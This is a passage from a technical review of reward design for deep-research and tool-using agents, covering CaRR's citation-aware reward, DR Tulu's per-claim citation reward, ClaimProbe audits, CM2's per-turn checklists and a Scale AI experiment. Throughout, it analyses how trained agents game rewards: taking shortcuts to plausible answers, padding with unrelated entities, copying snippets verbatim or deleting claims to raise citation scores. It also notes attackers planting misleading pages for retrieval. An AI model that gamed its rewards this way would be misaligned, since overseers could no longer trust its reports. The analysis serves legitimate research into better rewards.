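Zhang and colleagues set the weight $\alpha$ to 0.3, so the response earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.625 = 0.8875. A wrong answer earns 0 however good its evidence is, because $R_o$ multiplies both terms. Attempts that break the required format or exceed the limits on length or tool calls also earn 0.

Any correct answer earns at least 0.7, but how much the evidence matters depends on the other rollouts in the group. Suppose four rollouts earn 0, 0, 0.8875 and 1. Their advantages are −1.00, −1.00, 0.88 and 1.12, so both correct answers are strongly reinforced, and the one with better evidence slightly more. If all four are correct and earn 0.8875, 0.8875, 1 and 1, the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1. The less thorough answers are now penalized as heavily as the wrong answers in the first group. Plain GRPO would provide no training signal from the second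 group, because every outcome reward in it is 1.

The rubric reward therefore has the most influence on questions the policy can already answer, which are the ones where shortcuts cause harm.

### Results on short answers

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. They started with SFT on 832 trajectories from GLM-4.6, a larger model, then used reinforcement learning on 2,234 questions from DeepDive, a public dataset of questions generated by walking at random through a graph of linked facts and disguising the names. They sampled eight rollouts of up to 64,000 tokens for each question and used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge.

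Zhang and colleagues tested the models on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart, xbench-DeepSearch and the text-only part of GAIA, all of which have short answers. They ran each model with 64,000 tokens, as in training, and again with 128,000. The table shows scores averaged across the four benchmarks.

| Model | 4B, 64k | 4B, 128k | 30B, 64k | 30B, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 22.8 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
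| GRPO | 27.8 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| C-GRPO | 32.8 | 36.6 | 38.2 | 43.0 |

C-GRPO beats GRPO by about five points on the small model at 64k and eight at 128k. On the large model, the gains are 2.6 and 6.0 points.

Doubling the context from 64k to 128k adds seven or eight points to the SFT models' scores but only about one to the GRPO models', so at 128k the GRPO models score slightly lower than the SFT models they were trained from. This is partly because the SFT models run out of context more often at 64k, whereas any reinforcement learning with a length limit teaches an agent to finish in time. But the C-GRPO models were trained under the same limit and still gain four or five points from the longer context.

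The number of tool calls suggests that shortcuts explain the rest. An agent that has learned to stop once it has a plausible answer can't do much with a longer context. Early in training, the number of calls fell under both methods as the agents learned to avoid overlong attempts. It then rose slightly under GRPO before falling again, but kept rising under C-GRPO, whose share of correct answers in training stayed slightly above GRPO's.

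Zhang and colleagues also found an average of 10.1 criteria in BrowseComp questions that all three versions of the 30B model had answered correctly.

| Model | Pages cited | Names given | Supported | Connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| GRPO | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| C-GRPO | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

C-GRPO's improvement is weak evidence, because C-GRPO rewarded exactly these things. The drop under GRPO is more informative, because GRPO neither rewarded nor penalized evidence. Even after C-GRPO, a correct answer came with a connected chain for only about half of the criteria.

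The Ulanovskaya response shows that the habit hasn't entirely gone away. According to one clue, her husband blew his cover in Asia to a group of foreign officers. The agent found a page saying that an old acquaintance recognised him in Shanghai, noted in its reasoning that this didn't quite match the clue, and cited the page anyway.

C-GRPO's scores look low by late-2026 standards. Its best result on BrowseComp is 24.8, while Deng and colleagues report 74.4 for a 4B model and 91.2 for Kimi-K3, a large open model. We can't infer much about CaRR from this gap, because newer models score much higher before any such training. The model that Deng and colleagues trained started at 53.2.

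Their work offers another remedy for shortcuts, which is to write questions without them. They choose obscure subjects, hide the names of intermediate steps and blur exact values, so that "1863" becomes "the second half of the nineteenth century". A strong agent then attempts each draft, and they revise the ones it solves too easily. When they removed these precautions one by one, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 92.0% and the average number of retrieval calls fell from 92 to 31. The harder questions also made better training data. After SFT on 3,000 trajectories from these questions, a model scored 63.9 on BrowseComp, compared with 60.7 after SFT on trajectories with the same average number of calls from six public datasets, including DeepDive. An agent could still omit its evidence when answering such questions, so a reward like CaRR's might be useful there too.

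### Does it carry over to reports?

Zhang and colleagues then had the same agents write reports for DeepResearch Bench, although none had trained on reports. The 30B model scored 37.51 after SFT, 39.30 after GRPO and 41.99 after C-GRPO. For the 4B model, the figures were 33.81, 34.79 and 37.51. Most of C-GRPO's advantage over GRPO on the 30B model was in depth (4.2 points) and comprehensiveness (3.7), with smaller gains in readability and instruction-following.

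That is a real benefit of training on questions with one-line answers, and it makes sense that an agent that checks every clue would also cover a topic more fully. But 41.99 is below the 45.4 that Shao and colleagues reported for DR Tulu, a much smaller model trained directly on long reports. Zhang and colleagues give only the scores for report quality, not the benchmark's separate citation results, so it's unclear whether the reports also have better sources.

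### When partial credit misleads

To find out which parts of the method matter, Zhang and colleagues retrained the 4B model, changing one thing at a time. These are the results at 128k.

| Version | BrowseComp | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 14.1 | 30.3 |
| GRPO (weight 0) | 14.7 | 28.7 |
| C-GRPO, weight 0.1 | 13.0 | 30.8 |
| C-GRPO, weight 0.3 | 17.5 | 36.6 |
| C-GRPO, weight 0.5 | 17.0 | 32.4 |
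| Weight 0.3, no check for names | 16.5 | 34.3 |
| Weight 0.3, no connectivity check | 15.1 | 31.9 |
| Weight 0.3, rubric reward for wrong answers too | 13.3 | 27.1 |

Rewarding the evidence behind wrong answers did the most harm, lowering the BrowseComp score by 4.2 points and leaving the model worse than it was before reinforcement learning. Early in training, most attempts fail or run too long, so an attempt with some evidence and a wrong answer can score above average. In a group of eight rollouts, for example, five might run too long, two might give wrong answers with as much connected evidence as the best rollout, and one might be correct with the same amount of evidence. Their rewards would be 0, 0.3 and 1 respectively, with a mean of 0.2. Both wrong answers would be above the mean, so the update would make them more likely.

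Research on other tasks supports the rule that only correct answers should earn this extra credit. In *H²R* (2026), accuracy on mathematics fell from 45.65% to 39.13% when wrong solutions could earn credit for their steps, and 34.2% of wrong solutions got high scores this way. *OpenReward* (2025) describes a judge that learns to use search tools. The judge searched too much when it was rewarded for using tools even if its final judgment was wrong, and too little when tool use earned no reward.

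Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision*. Their method, E-GRPO, gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong answer up to 0.3, depending on how many of the question's hidden entities appear in the agent's reasoning. They argue that an agent that finds the right actor and film but names the wrong director has done better than one that found nothing. Their data partly support this. Correct attempts found more of the entities than failed ones on 1,939 questions and fewer on 487. In their tests, E-GRPO beat GRPO on all four deep search benchmarks, by 0.6 to 1.4 points with a 30B model and by up to 3.9 points with a 7B model.

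Zhang and colleagues also tested E-GRPO, which did better than their argument against it would suggest. At 128k it beat GRPO by about two points on the small model and 1.4 on the large one, though at 64k it scored two points lower than GRPO on the large model. It stayed well behind C-GRPO throughout.

So credit for wrong answers isn't always harmful. Its effect probably depends on how reliably it tracks progress. E-GRPO counts entities that the question's author recorded as correct, so an agent that earns credit has usually found part of the right path. CaRR accepts any name that the cited pages support, and a wrong answer can come with a well-documented chain of wrong names. If CaRR didn't require a correct answer, it would reward the policy for that chain. E-GRPO can't discourage shortcuts, though, because it gives every correct answer the same reward.

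The reward requires a correct answer, so if all eight rollouts are wrong, they all receive 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question. *HaPRL* (2026), whose agents search with images, uses the same kind of reward and has the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, credits this design with ending reward hacking in one agent but warns that it fails when almost every attempt is wrong. For that case, it suggests running SFT first, giving partial credit or increasing difficulty gradually.

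The connectivity check addresses a different kind of misleading credit. Zhang and colleagues found that without the check, the agent learned to satisfy isolated criteria with entities unrelated to its answer. Scores fell by 2.4 points on BrowseComp and 4.7 points on average, even though only correct answers could earn the reward. The rest of a response can therefore be misleading even when its final answer is correct, and partial credit for separate facts can still reward padding.

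The results for the rubric weight are less clear. Zhang and colleagues describe a gradual improvement up to 0.3 and a decline after it, which they attribute to the rubric distracting the model from finding the answer. This is plausible, because at a weight of 0.5 a correct answer with no connected evidence earns 0.5, halfway between a wrong answer and a fully documented one. But 0.5 is the only higher value they tried, and it scored just half a point lower than 0.3 on BrowseComp, compared with 7.8 points lower on GAIA. At 0.1, the BrowseComp score was lower than with no rubric. With one training run per setting, 0.3 looks like a reasonable choice but not a precise optimum.

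### How far to trust the judge

All of this depends on the judge's verdicts about names and evidence. Zhang and colleagues checked these by hand for 10 trajectories. The judge was right about the names for 97.7% of 128 hidden entities and about the evidence for 95.1% of 164 criteria.

Ten trajectories is a very small sample, and verdicts within a trajectory aren't independent, because one confusing page can affect several of them. A 5% error rate also matters more here than in a simple average, because one wrong verdict near the answer can disconnect everything behind it in the chain. If eight criteria reach the evidence check and errors are independent, about a third of responses will contain at least one wrong verdict.

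The trajectories also came from the SFT model, which had never trained against this judge. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the judge accepts, so a trained agent may produce more of the borderline cases that the judge gets wrong. Checking the judge again on C-GRPO trajectories would have shown whether it was still as accurate.

### What open reports lack

Zhang and colleagues concede that their criteria depend on the structure of synthetic multi-hop questions, and that the method may not transfer directly to open questions, where some requirements are unstated. They regard short-answer training as a good proxy for research reports because both require long searches, and the results on DeepResearch Bench partly support this.

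CaRR needs less preparation than other methods that give search agents detailed credit. It needs only a question and its answer, and a language model works out the rest. *STAMP* (2026) requires a graph of the hidden entities behind each training question. *EG-GRPO* (2026) requires a list of the claims that the agent must find evidence for, but it can reward the step at which the agent first finds that evidence. CaRR gives one reward to the whole trajectory, whereas CM2, a method for tool-using agents, has a checklist for every turn.

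But a question like the one about corporate social responsibility reporting has no hidden entities to name and no single answer. Without an answer, the graph search has no starting point, and there is no equivalent of $R_o$ to keep a well-documented mistake from earning credit. Developers could still have a judge compare the text with the cited pages, as CaRR does, but they would need another way to decide which facts matter and whether the whole report is right.

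## ClaimProbe and the per-claim citation reward: checking a report one claim at a time

DR Tulu's training included a citation reward for open reports. To assign it, a judge compares each claim with its cited source. Shao and colleagues used this reward alongside the rubric reward and small rewards for searching and correct formatting.

### How DR Tulu scores citations

During a run, the program stores every snippet that the agent's searches return, using the snippet's identifier as the key. A language model then extracts the claims from the finished report and lists the identifiers that each claim cites. If a claim cites several snippets, the program joins them into one text.

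The judge rates how well this text supports the claim (1 for fully, 0.5 for partly, 0 for not at all). Shao and colleagues call this score recall, $r$. The judge also rates whether the text is relevant to the claim (1 or 0), and they call this score precision, $p$. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. Recall is 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't, and precision is 1 either way.

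An F1 score, a standard way of combining recall and precision, gives each claim a single number $f$. The citation reward combines the mean of these with a check on the identifiers:

$$f = \frac{2rp}{r+p}, \qquad r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

If $r$ and $p$ are both 0, so is $f$. $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is the share of the report's identifiers that match a snippet in the store. It is 0 if the report cites nothing.

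Suppose a report on the desalination question makes these four claims (invented, like the snippets):

| Claim | What it cites | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse osmosis uses 3 to 4 kWh per cubic metre | A snippet with that range | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brine harms sea life near every outlet | A snippet that reports harm near some outlets | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Recycling wastewater uses half as much energy | Nothing, but it needs a source | 0 | 1 | 0 |
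| The city should weigh energy use against harm from brine | Nothing, and it needs no source | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean F1 is 2.67/4 = 0.67. Both identifiers resolve, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.80.

Half of that 0.80 comes from citing snippets that exist. If the agent swapped the two snippets, so that the energy claim cited the one about brine and vice versa, the mean F1 would fall to 0.25 but the reward would still be 0.55. Once every rollout in a group cites only real identifiers, they all get the same 0.4, so it no longer affects how they compare.

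The precision verdict rarely changes the score. A text that supports a claim even partly is also relevant to it, and a text that doesn't support the claim gets an F1 of 0 whether or not it is relevant. In practice, the F1 equals the support rating, except that 0.5 becomes 0.67.

The reward also doesn't discourage surplus citations. The program joins a claim's snippets before the judge reads them, so an agent can attach five and get full marks even if only one supports the claim. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a later training method, has the judge check a claim's sources both one by one and together, which can reveal the ones that contribute nothing.

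The opposite problem arises when a report repeats a fact, for example in its conclusion, because a judge may decide that the repeated claim needs another citation. *Thomson* (2026), which evaluates research reports in a similar way, has an extra step that lets a repeated claim inherit support from where the report cited a source for it.

A bigger weakness is that the reward covers only the claims in the report. In the example, finding a source for the wastewater claim would raise the reward from 0.80 to 0.95, but deleting the claim would raise it to 0.93 without further searching. The deletion would make the report worse, because the question was whether to build desalination plants or recycle wastewater. Only the rubric reward can prevent the deletion, and only if one of its criteria requires the comparison.

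### What the reward changed

An agent can also get a high citation score by copying a sentence word for word from a snippet, because the snippet then fully supports the sentence. Shao and colleagues give this as an example of reward hacking that DR Tulu can suppress by adding rubric criteria that penalize it.

To test whether the citation reward helped, Shao and colleagues split one training run into two branches and kept the reward in only one. The branches performed comparably. Shao and colleagues conclude that the rubric reward, rather than the auxiliary rewards, produced DR Tulu's gains. In the main run, the citation reward was on for only the first 650 of 4,000 steps.

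This is hard to reconcile with the SQAv2 results, where most of the improvement from reinforcement learning was in citations. The judge that applies the rubric receives the report but not the snippets, so it isn't obvious how its verdicts would teach the agent to cite accurately. Two branches of one run also share everything the model learned before the split, so the comparison shows what the reward adds to a run already under way. Most of the reward's effect may have come earlier.

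Another experiment by Shao and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a model for 500 steps with a single general rubric for every question. Its score on SQAv2, where citations make up half the score, rose from 73.4 to 80.6, while its scores on the other three benchmarks fell. So something other than question-specific criteria raised the SQAv2 score. If this run used the same settings as the main one, the citation reward is the most likely cause. A run that left out the citation reward from the start would confirm or rule this out.

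### ClaimProbe

Claim-by-claim checking is older than deep research agents. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, traces it to FActScore (2023), which compares individual facts in a text with a reference source, and SAFE (2024), which looks the facts up with a search engine. VeriScore (2024) removes unverifiable statements before checking the rest. According to the survey, a 2023 audit of AI search engines found that the cited sources fully supported only about half of the engines' sentences.

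ClaimProbe, an audit method from August 2026, applies this approach to deep research reports. It splits a report into claims and measures hallucination (made-up content), misattribution (citing a source for something it doesn't support) and citation hygiene (whether the citations are in good order). It also adds a measure of how many of the necessary facts the report includes. Its main finding is that reports can fail on these measures while their rubric scores stay stable.

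This is expected, given how rubrics work. A rubric score depends on the listed criteria, but most sentences in a long report concern something else. If no criterion covers when the first large desalination plants opened, a report can give the wrong decade without losing points. Criteria drawn from an evidence tree reduce this problem but don't remove it, as Zhu and colleagues found with their corrupted reports.

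A companion system, ClaimWriter, reduced hallucination by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5 and raised the recall of necessary facts by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. If 20% of a system's claims had been hallucinations, for example, this reduction would bring the share down to between 4% and 8%. The combination matters more than either figure because an agent can reduce hallucination by deleting doubtful claims, as in the wastewater example, but deleting claims can't increase the number of necessary facts in the report.

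### Unsupported claims and false ones

A claim without a supporting source may still be true, so *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, audits claims in two stages. The auditor first checks whether anything in the agent's trajectory supports the claim, including qualifiers such as the period it refers to. If the trajectory is inconclusive, the auditor looks for outside evidence, which may verify the claim, refute it or leave it unresolved. A claim counts as a hallucination only if the trajectory doesn't support it and outside evidence refutes it.

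Without the second stage, every unsupported claim would count as a hallucination, and between 43% and 91% of the flagged claims would be false alarms because outside evidence confirms them.

A verifier can also be wrong when it rejects a claim. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an automatic verifier compared a system's answers with the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines and rejected 606 claims. An audit found that 284 of these did contradict the guidelines, 235 were consistent with them and had been rejected by mistake, and 37 followed a different version of the guidelines. Many of the 606 were repeats, so these shares are less certain than they would be for 606 distinct claims. Still, a reward based on this verifier would have penalized the system for many correct statements.

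Some of the real errors in that audit were subtle. In one type, a treatment that the guidelines said "should be considered" became one that "is recommended". In another, a statement that was correct for one group of patients was applied to a broader group. DR Tulu's judge would have to decide whether such a claim has full or partial support, and that decision changes F1 by only a third of a point.

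Human experts aren't an easy remedy. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims whose correct labels the researchers already knew. The specialists got only 60.8% right without assistance.

How a training reward should treat unsupported claims depends on what the developer wants. DR Tulu's reward gives 0 both to a claim that its source contradicts and to one that the source doesn't mention. That is reasonable if the goal is a report that readers can check, because a source that doesn't support a claim can't help them confirm it, even if the claim is true. But a developer who wants to discourage false statements in particular needs to distinguish the two cases. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), which tests how well agents revise their reports, distinguishes them by marking each claim as supported, contradicted or insufficiently evidenced.

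### Four questions about a citation

Suppose a rubric for the desalination question includes the criterion "supports its claims with good citations". A judge could reasonably take this to mean any of four things:

- Does the source exist?
- Does it support the claim?
- Is it reliable?
- Did the report leave out evidence against the claim?

In two examples from *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of investment research, the answers to the first two questions differ. One report stated that the UK's competition authority had closed its investigation of Amazon's marketplace in February 2024 and cited the authority's own page on the case. The page is real, but it gives the closing date as 3 November. Another report correctly put Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion but cited a page that had never existed, as far as the benchmark's developers could tell from a web archive. DR Tulu's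 identifier check would catch the invented page, but only the support rating could catch the wrong date.

Current agents are much better at citing sources that exist than sources that support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), the strongest models' links worked more than 94% of the time and led to relevant pages more than 80% of the time, but only 39% to 77% of their citations supported the facts they were cited for. An agent can earn 40% of DR Tulu's citation reward with valid identifiers alone, but strong models already do well on that part.

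More searching didn't help either. When Onweller and colleagues increased the number of tool calls from 2 to 150, factual accuracy fell by about 42% on average across two leading models. DR Tulu rewards the agent for up to three search queries and DeepRubric for up to six tool calls, so neither encourages anything close to 150 calls.

Support also depends on which claims the judge examines. FACT, the citation check in DeepResearch Bench, pairs each statement with the web address it cites, removes duplicates and has a judge compare the statement with the page. It skips uncited statements, so a report with ten well-sourced claims and ninety unsourced ones could get a perfect accuracy score. FACT also counts the citations that are supported by their pages, but a longer report has more chances to add to that count. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) therefore recommends giving report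 length alongside the count, though it includes no FACT results for its own agent.

Source reliability gets much less attention. Shao and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to prefer peer-reviewed papers and other authoritative sources when it wrote DR Tulu's SFT trajectories. The citation reward doesn't check whether a source is authoritative, so citing an anonymous blog post gets the same reward as citing a clinical trial if its text supports the claim equally well. An agent trained on this reward alone would have no incentive to look for the trial. *Autonomous Research Agents* adds that an attacker can plant misleading material where an agent will retrieve it, in which case the citation will accurately reflect its source but be worthless as evidence.

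The closest thing to a reliability check in the DR Tulu work is one of four measures in a separate test of 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, which Shao and colleagues wrote with medical experts. It checks whether the report includes the type of evidence requested in the question. This suits clinical genetics, where a question can specify the evidence required. For the desalination question, a developer would first have to decide how a government report ranks against an engineering study.

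Missing contrary evidence is the hardest to detect, because a report can mislead even when every sentence has a good source. Suppose the desalination report cites two careful studies of brine damage and omits five that found little damage. Every claim would pass a support check. *DeepTRACE*, an audit of AI search engines and deep research agents, found that the systems often gave one-sided and very confident answers to debate questions. Their deep research modes were less overconfident but still highly one-sided.

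A list of necessary facts can help here if it includes contrary ones. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) measures how many key points a report covers and whether any of its statements conflict with them. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) searches the agent's trajectory for important information the agent neglected. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed and Banerjee (2026) propose but do not test a measure of how openly a report deals with conflicting evidence, which they call contradiction transparency.

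The checks cover the four questions very unevenly:

| Question | Checks that address it |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | DR Tulu's reward (among the run's snippets); CaRR (among the pages the agent saw); Onweller and colleagues (whether the link works) |
| Does it support the claim? | All of the above; FACT; ClaimProbe, as misattribution |
| Is it reliable? | DR Tulu's genetics test, for the type of evidence only |
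| Did the report leave out contrary evidence? | *DeepTRACE*, for debate questions; *DeepResearchGym* and ClaimProbe, if the evidence is among the points a report needs |

Existence and support are easier to check because the judge needs only a claim and its source. Detecting that a report has ignored five studies requires information about those studies, which the report and its citations don't provide. The rubric is a better place to check for omissions, since whoever writes the criteria can look for opposing evidence before training starts. DeepRubric's evidence trees, which have branches on risks and alternatives, could supply a criterion such as "mentions the studies that found little damage from brine".

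## CM2: a checklist for every turn of a tool-using agent

Some agents carry out tasks instead of writing reports. A customer asks an airline's agent to move a booking. The agent looks up the reservation, finds another flight, makes the change and replies, and the customer then asks for something else. A string comparison can't grade such a conversation, because a good agent may have to ask a clarifying question or suggest a cheaper option. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CM2*, grade it with a separate checklist for each turn. (They are a different group from the one behind CaRR.)

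A turn starts with the user's message and ends with the agent's reply. It consists of one or more steps. At each step, the agent reasons privately and then either calls tools or replies.

### Building a checklist from a finished conversation

CM2's checklists come from existing conversations. Zhang and colleagues started with 310,000 synthetic tool-use conversations published by Nvidia, many of them flawed. Simple rules removed about 30,000. GPT-5 then checked each remaining conversation up to six times, discarding it after the first failed check, which left 30,000. Zhang and colleagues used 8,000 of these for SFT and another 8,000, all with several turns and steps, for reinforcement learning.

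For each turn, GPT-5 infers what the user wanted and what the agent had to achieve, then writes a short list of yes-or-no items. Each item must test one thing that a judge can observe in the conversation, and includes a pass condition, examples of failure and a pointer to the passage in the original conversation it is based on. Labelling one conversation costs about $0.10, so the whole training set cost roughly $800.

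Suppose a customer writes, "I'm on Friday's flight from Lisbon to Vienna. Please move me to Saturday morning and tell me what it costs." In the original conversation, the agent fetched the booking, searched for Saturday flights, changed the booking and reported the extra fare. The checklist for this turn (an invented one) might be:

| | Item | Where the judge looks | Depends on | Strict | Weight |
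|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Did the agent obtain the details of the booking? | Tool response | – | Yes | 0.2 |
| B | Did the agent obtain a list of Saturday morning flights? | Tool response | A | Yes | 0.2 |
| C | Did the agent call the change-booking tool with a Saturday morning flight? | Tool call | B | Yes | 0.4 |
| D | Does the reply state the extra fare from the search results? | Final reply | B | No | 0.2 |

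The weights in each turn add up to 1. One of the paper's items comes from a conversation in which the payment for a van exceeds the user's $500 target. The agent passes if it suggests a way to lower the cost and doesn't go on to write the caption and hashtags the user also mentioned. Many different suggestions would satisfy this item.

### From checklist to reward

During training, the policy goes through the conversation again from the beginning, with the user's original messages. After every step, the judge reads the conversation so far and decides which checklist items the policy has satisfied. The judge is a small open model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time.

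The agent receives an item's weight as reward once, at the step where the item is first satisfied, and only if the items it depends on were satisfied before that step. If the agent guesses the extra fare without searching for flights, it gets no reward for item D, even if the guess is right.

Once the agent replies, the rollout continues only if every strict item has passed. The user's messages are fixed, so the next one might be "Great, now add a bag to the Saturday flight," which would make no sense if the customer were still booked on Friday.

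The reward for the rollout is the average score of its turns:

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{c} w_{t,c}\,v_{t,c}$$

Here $w_{t,c}$ is the weight of item $c$ in turn $t$, $v_{t,c}$ is 1 if the item earned credit and 0 if it didn't, and $L$ is the number of turns. A rollout that scores 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 in three turns gets 1.6/3 = 0.53.

The paper's notation suggests that $L$ counts only the turns the rollout reached, not all the turns in the original conversation. This choice can change which rollout gets the higher reward. Suppose another rollout satisfies items A, B and D but never changes the booking. It scores 0.6 in the first turn and then ends, because C is strict. Its reward is 0.2 if the score is divided by the three planned turns, but 0.6 if it is divided by the one turn reached, which is more than the rollout that got through the whole conversation receives. It would therefore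 be better for implementations to divide by the planned number of turns.

Unlike DR Tulu, CM2 doesn't divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation, so a small difference in reward produces a small update.

### How finely to assign the reward

Zhang and colleagues separate two choices. One is how finely to cut the criteria, from a single overall judgment to many specific items. The other is how finely to assign the resulting reward along the trajectory, and for this they compared three versions:

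- At the trajectory level, everything the agent wrote in the conversation gets the same advantage, based on $R$.
- At the turn level, the agent's score for each turn is compared with the other rollouts' scores for that turn.
- At the step level, each step gets its own advantage, based on the items that the agent could have satisfied at that point.

When an item takes several steps, the step-level version of CM2 "backfills" the credit to every step between meeting the item's prerequisites and satisfying the item. Suppose three out of four rollouts change the booking, so the average for item C is 0.75. In the three successful rollouts, each step from the end of the flight search to the change itself gets 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 for that item. In the fourth, each step after the search gets −0.75.

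The argument for this version is that it identifies where the policy went wrong, which a single score for the whole trajectory can't do.

On the validation set, the step-level version learned fastest at first, followed by the turn-level version. Both later collapsed, the step-level one earlier and more severely, while the trajectory-level version stayed stable and kept improving. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapses to noise from the judge's mistakes and variation in the tools' responses, because finer credit assignment feeds each error into the update separately instead of averaging it with the rest.

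For example, if the judge marks item C in the checklist as satisfied one step too early and the agent then changes the booking correctly, the trajectory's total is still right. At the step level, though, the step where the agent changes the booking gets no credit for item C, because the item was already marked as satisfied.

Early termination may also contribute. If half the rollouts fail a strict item in each turn, only 12 of a group of 48 reach the third turn, and comparisons among them are less reliable. Zhang and colleagues found that groups of 48 earned higher rewards than groups of 24, and they attribute this partly to having more samples in later turns.

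CM2 describes its approach as "Sparse in assignment; Dense in criteria." The experiment supports sparse assignment. CM2 includes no model trained with coarse criteria, so its case for dense criteria rests on the argument that a yes-or-no verdict on a specific question is steadier than an overall score.

Two other groups also had trouble with finer credit assignment. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), a model trained with a separate advantage for each turn scored 33.0 on multi-turn tasks, while a model trained with one advantage per trajectory scored 35.6. The turn-level version was crude because its advantages didn't average to zero.

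Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained an airline-booking agent that solved 58% of test tasks before reinforcement learning. It reached 68% with a reward only for the outcome, but fell to 54% with a reward for each turn. They attribute about 70% of that 14-point gap to a difference in learning rate, which leaves around four points for the reward itself. After they recalibrated the per-turn rewards to match how well each type of action predicted success, the agent reached 69.5%. Rewarding individual turns can therefore work, but here it took a lot of tuning to gain 1.5 points over the outcome-only reward.

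### What CM2 gained

CM2 simulates the more than 5,000 tools in its training conversations, because building working versions of them all would have been impractical. If the agent makes exactly the same call as in the original conversation, the simulator returns the recorded response. Otherwise, a language model generates a plausible one, using the conversation's other tool calls as examples.

The policy started as an 8-billion-parameter base model. Zhang and colleagues compared it at three stages of training with two open models, one of which was the judge. They used three tests of tool use: BFCL-V4, ToolSandbox and τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service.

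| Model | τ²-Bench | BFCL-V4, multi-turn | BFCL-V4, web search | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first SFT | 18.6 | 19.4 | 14.0 | 56.2 |
| After more SFT, on the reinforcement learning conversations | 18.4 | 26.8 | 13.5 | 55.3 |
| CM2 | 26.8 | 36.5 | 27.5 | 68.2 |
| The judge | 32.0 | 34.3 | 20.5 | 65.2 |
| An open 8B reasoning model | 32.0 | 37.0 | 15.0 | 65.5 |

The model in the second row is the fairest baseline because it learned from the same conversations by imitating them. CM2 beats it by 8.4 points on τ²-Bench, 9.8 and 14 on the two parts of BFCL-V4, and 12.9 on ToolSandbox. CM2 also beats its own judge on everything except τ²-Bench. An agent can evidently learn from a judge that is worse at the task, since checking whether a booking has changed is easier than changing it.

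The result on τ²-Bench is weaker partly because some of its tasks need over 30,000 tokens and up to 200 turns, while CM2 trained on conversations of up to 10,000 tokens and 30 turns. When Zhang and colleagues trained the 8B reasoning model on 5,000 synthetic conversations made for this benchmark, its score rose to 41.4, compared with 32.8 after SFT on the same data. The biggest gain over SFT was on telecom tasks (from 23.7 to 37.0), which the training data didn't cover.

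All of these comparisons are with SFT. Without a run that used another reward on the same conversations, such as one overall rating from the same judge, it's hard to know how much of the gain comes from checklists and how much from reinforcement learning in general. The main run used 64 GPUs for 680 hours, or about 43,500 GPU-hours, which is more than DR Tulu's 27,000 for a model of the same size.

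### Scale AI's experiment

Scale AI, a company that sells training data, has reported gains from a similar reward. *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (Dumitru, Rane and colleagues, 2026) describes an April experiment with 3,000 tool-use tasks, each with its own rubric. The team trained Qwen2.5-14B, an older open model, with LoRA, which saves compute by updating only a small set of added weights. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each rubric item as pass or fail, and the reward was the share of essential items passed.

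Dumitru and colleagues published one of the tasks, for which they wrote 47 rubric items. A manager asks for a comparison of billing tickets in October and early November, the last login of whoever wrote the first comment on the earliest-resolved ticket, and a comparison of customer feedback with the previous year. In the sample attempt, the agent retrieved the billing tickets but followed up ticket 46 instead of ticket 48, so it reported the wrong employee's login. It then looked for customer feedback in a stock-market tool and downloaded a year of share prices.

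The test was MCP Atlas, Scale AI's own benchmark, which has 1,000 tasks that use real tools. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect models to tools.) A judge compares the agent's final answer with a list of facts and scores each fact 1, 0.5 or 0. Coverage is the average of these scores, and an agent normally passes a task if its coverage is at least 0.75.

| | Before | After |
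|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 23.5% | 30.4% |
| Tasks with coverage of at least 0.5 | 15.8% | 31.9% |
| Tasks with coverage of at least 0.75 | 7.7% | 17.3% |

The pass rate more than doubled, but from a very low base. On the leaderboard at Scale Labs, the company's research site, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passes 59.5% of tasks and the best model passes 88.1%. The comparison is rough because the company changed the judge and the limit on tool calls in April.

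The trained agent also chose more suitable tools, repeated fewer calls and learned to stop. Before training, it often ran until it hit the step limit. Some of the improvement may come just from learning to stop, which a much simpler reward could have taught.

Dumitru and colleagues argue that the rubric was necessary because an outcome reward would have given zero to the 85% or more of trajectories that didn't fully solve the task, but they didn't compare the two. An outcome reward can also give partial credit. MCP Atlas already does this for each correct fact in the final answer, and they could have used the same kind of score as the reward without grading any tool calls. Their first takeaway is that high-quality data materially improves tool use, but they trained on only one dataset, and the post ends by inviting readers to ask about it. The gain is probably real, but the post is weak evidence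 about what caused it.

### A different route to the same result

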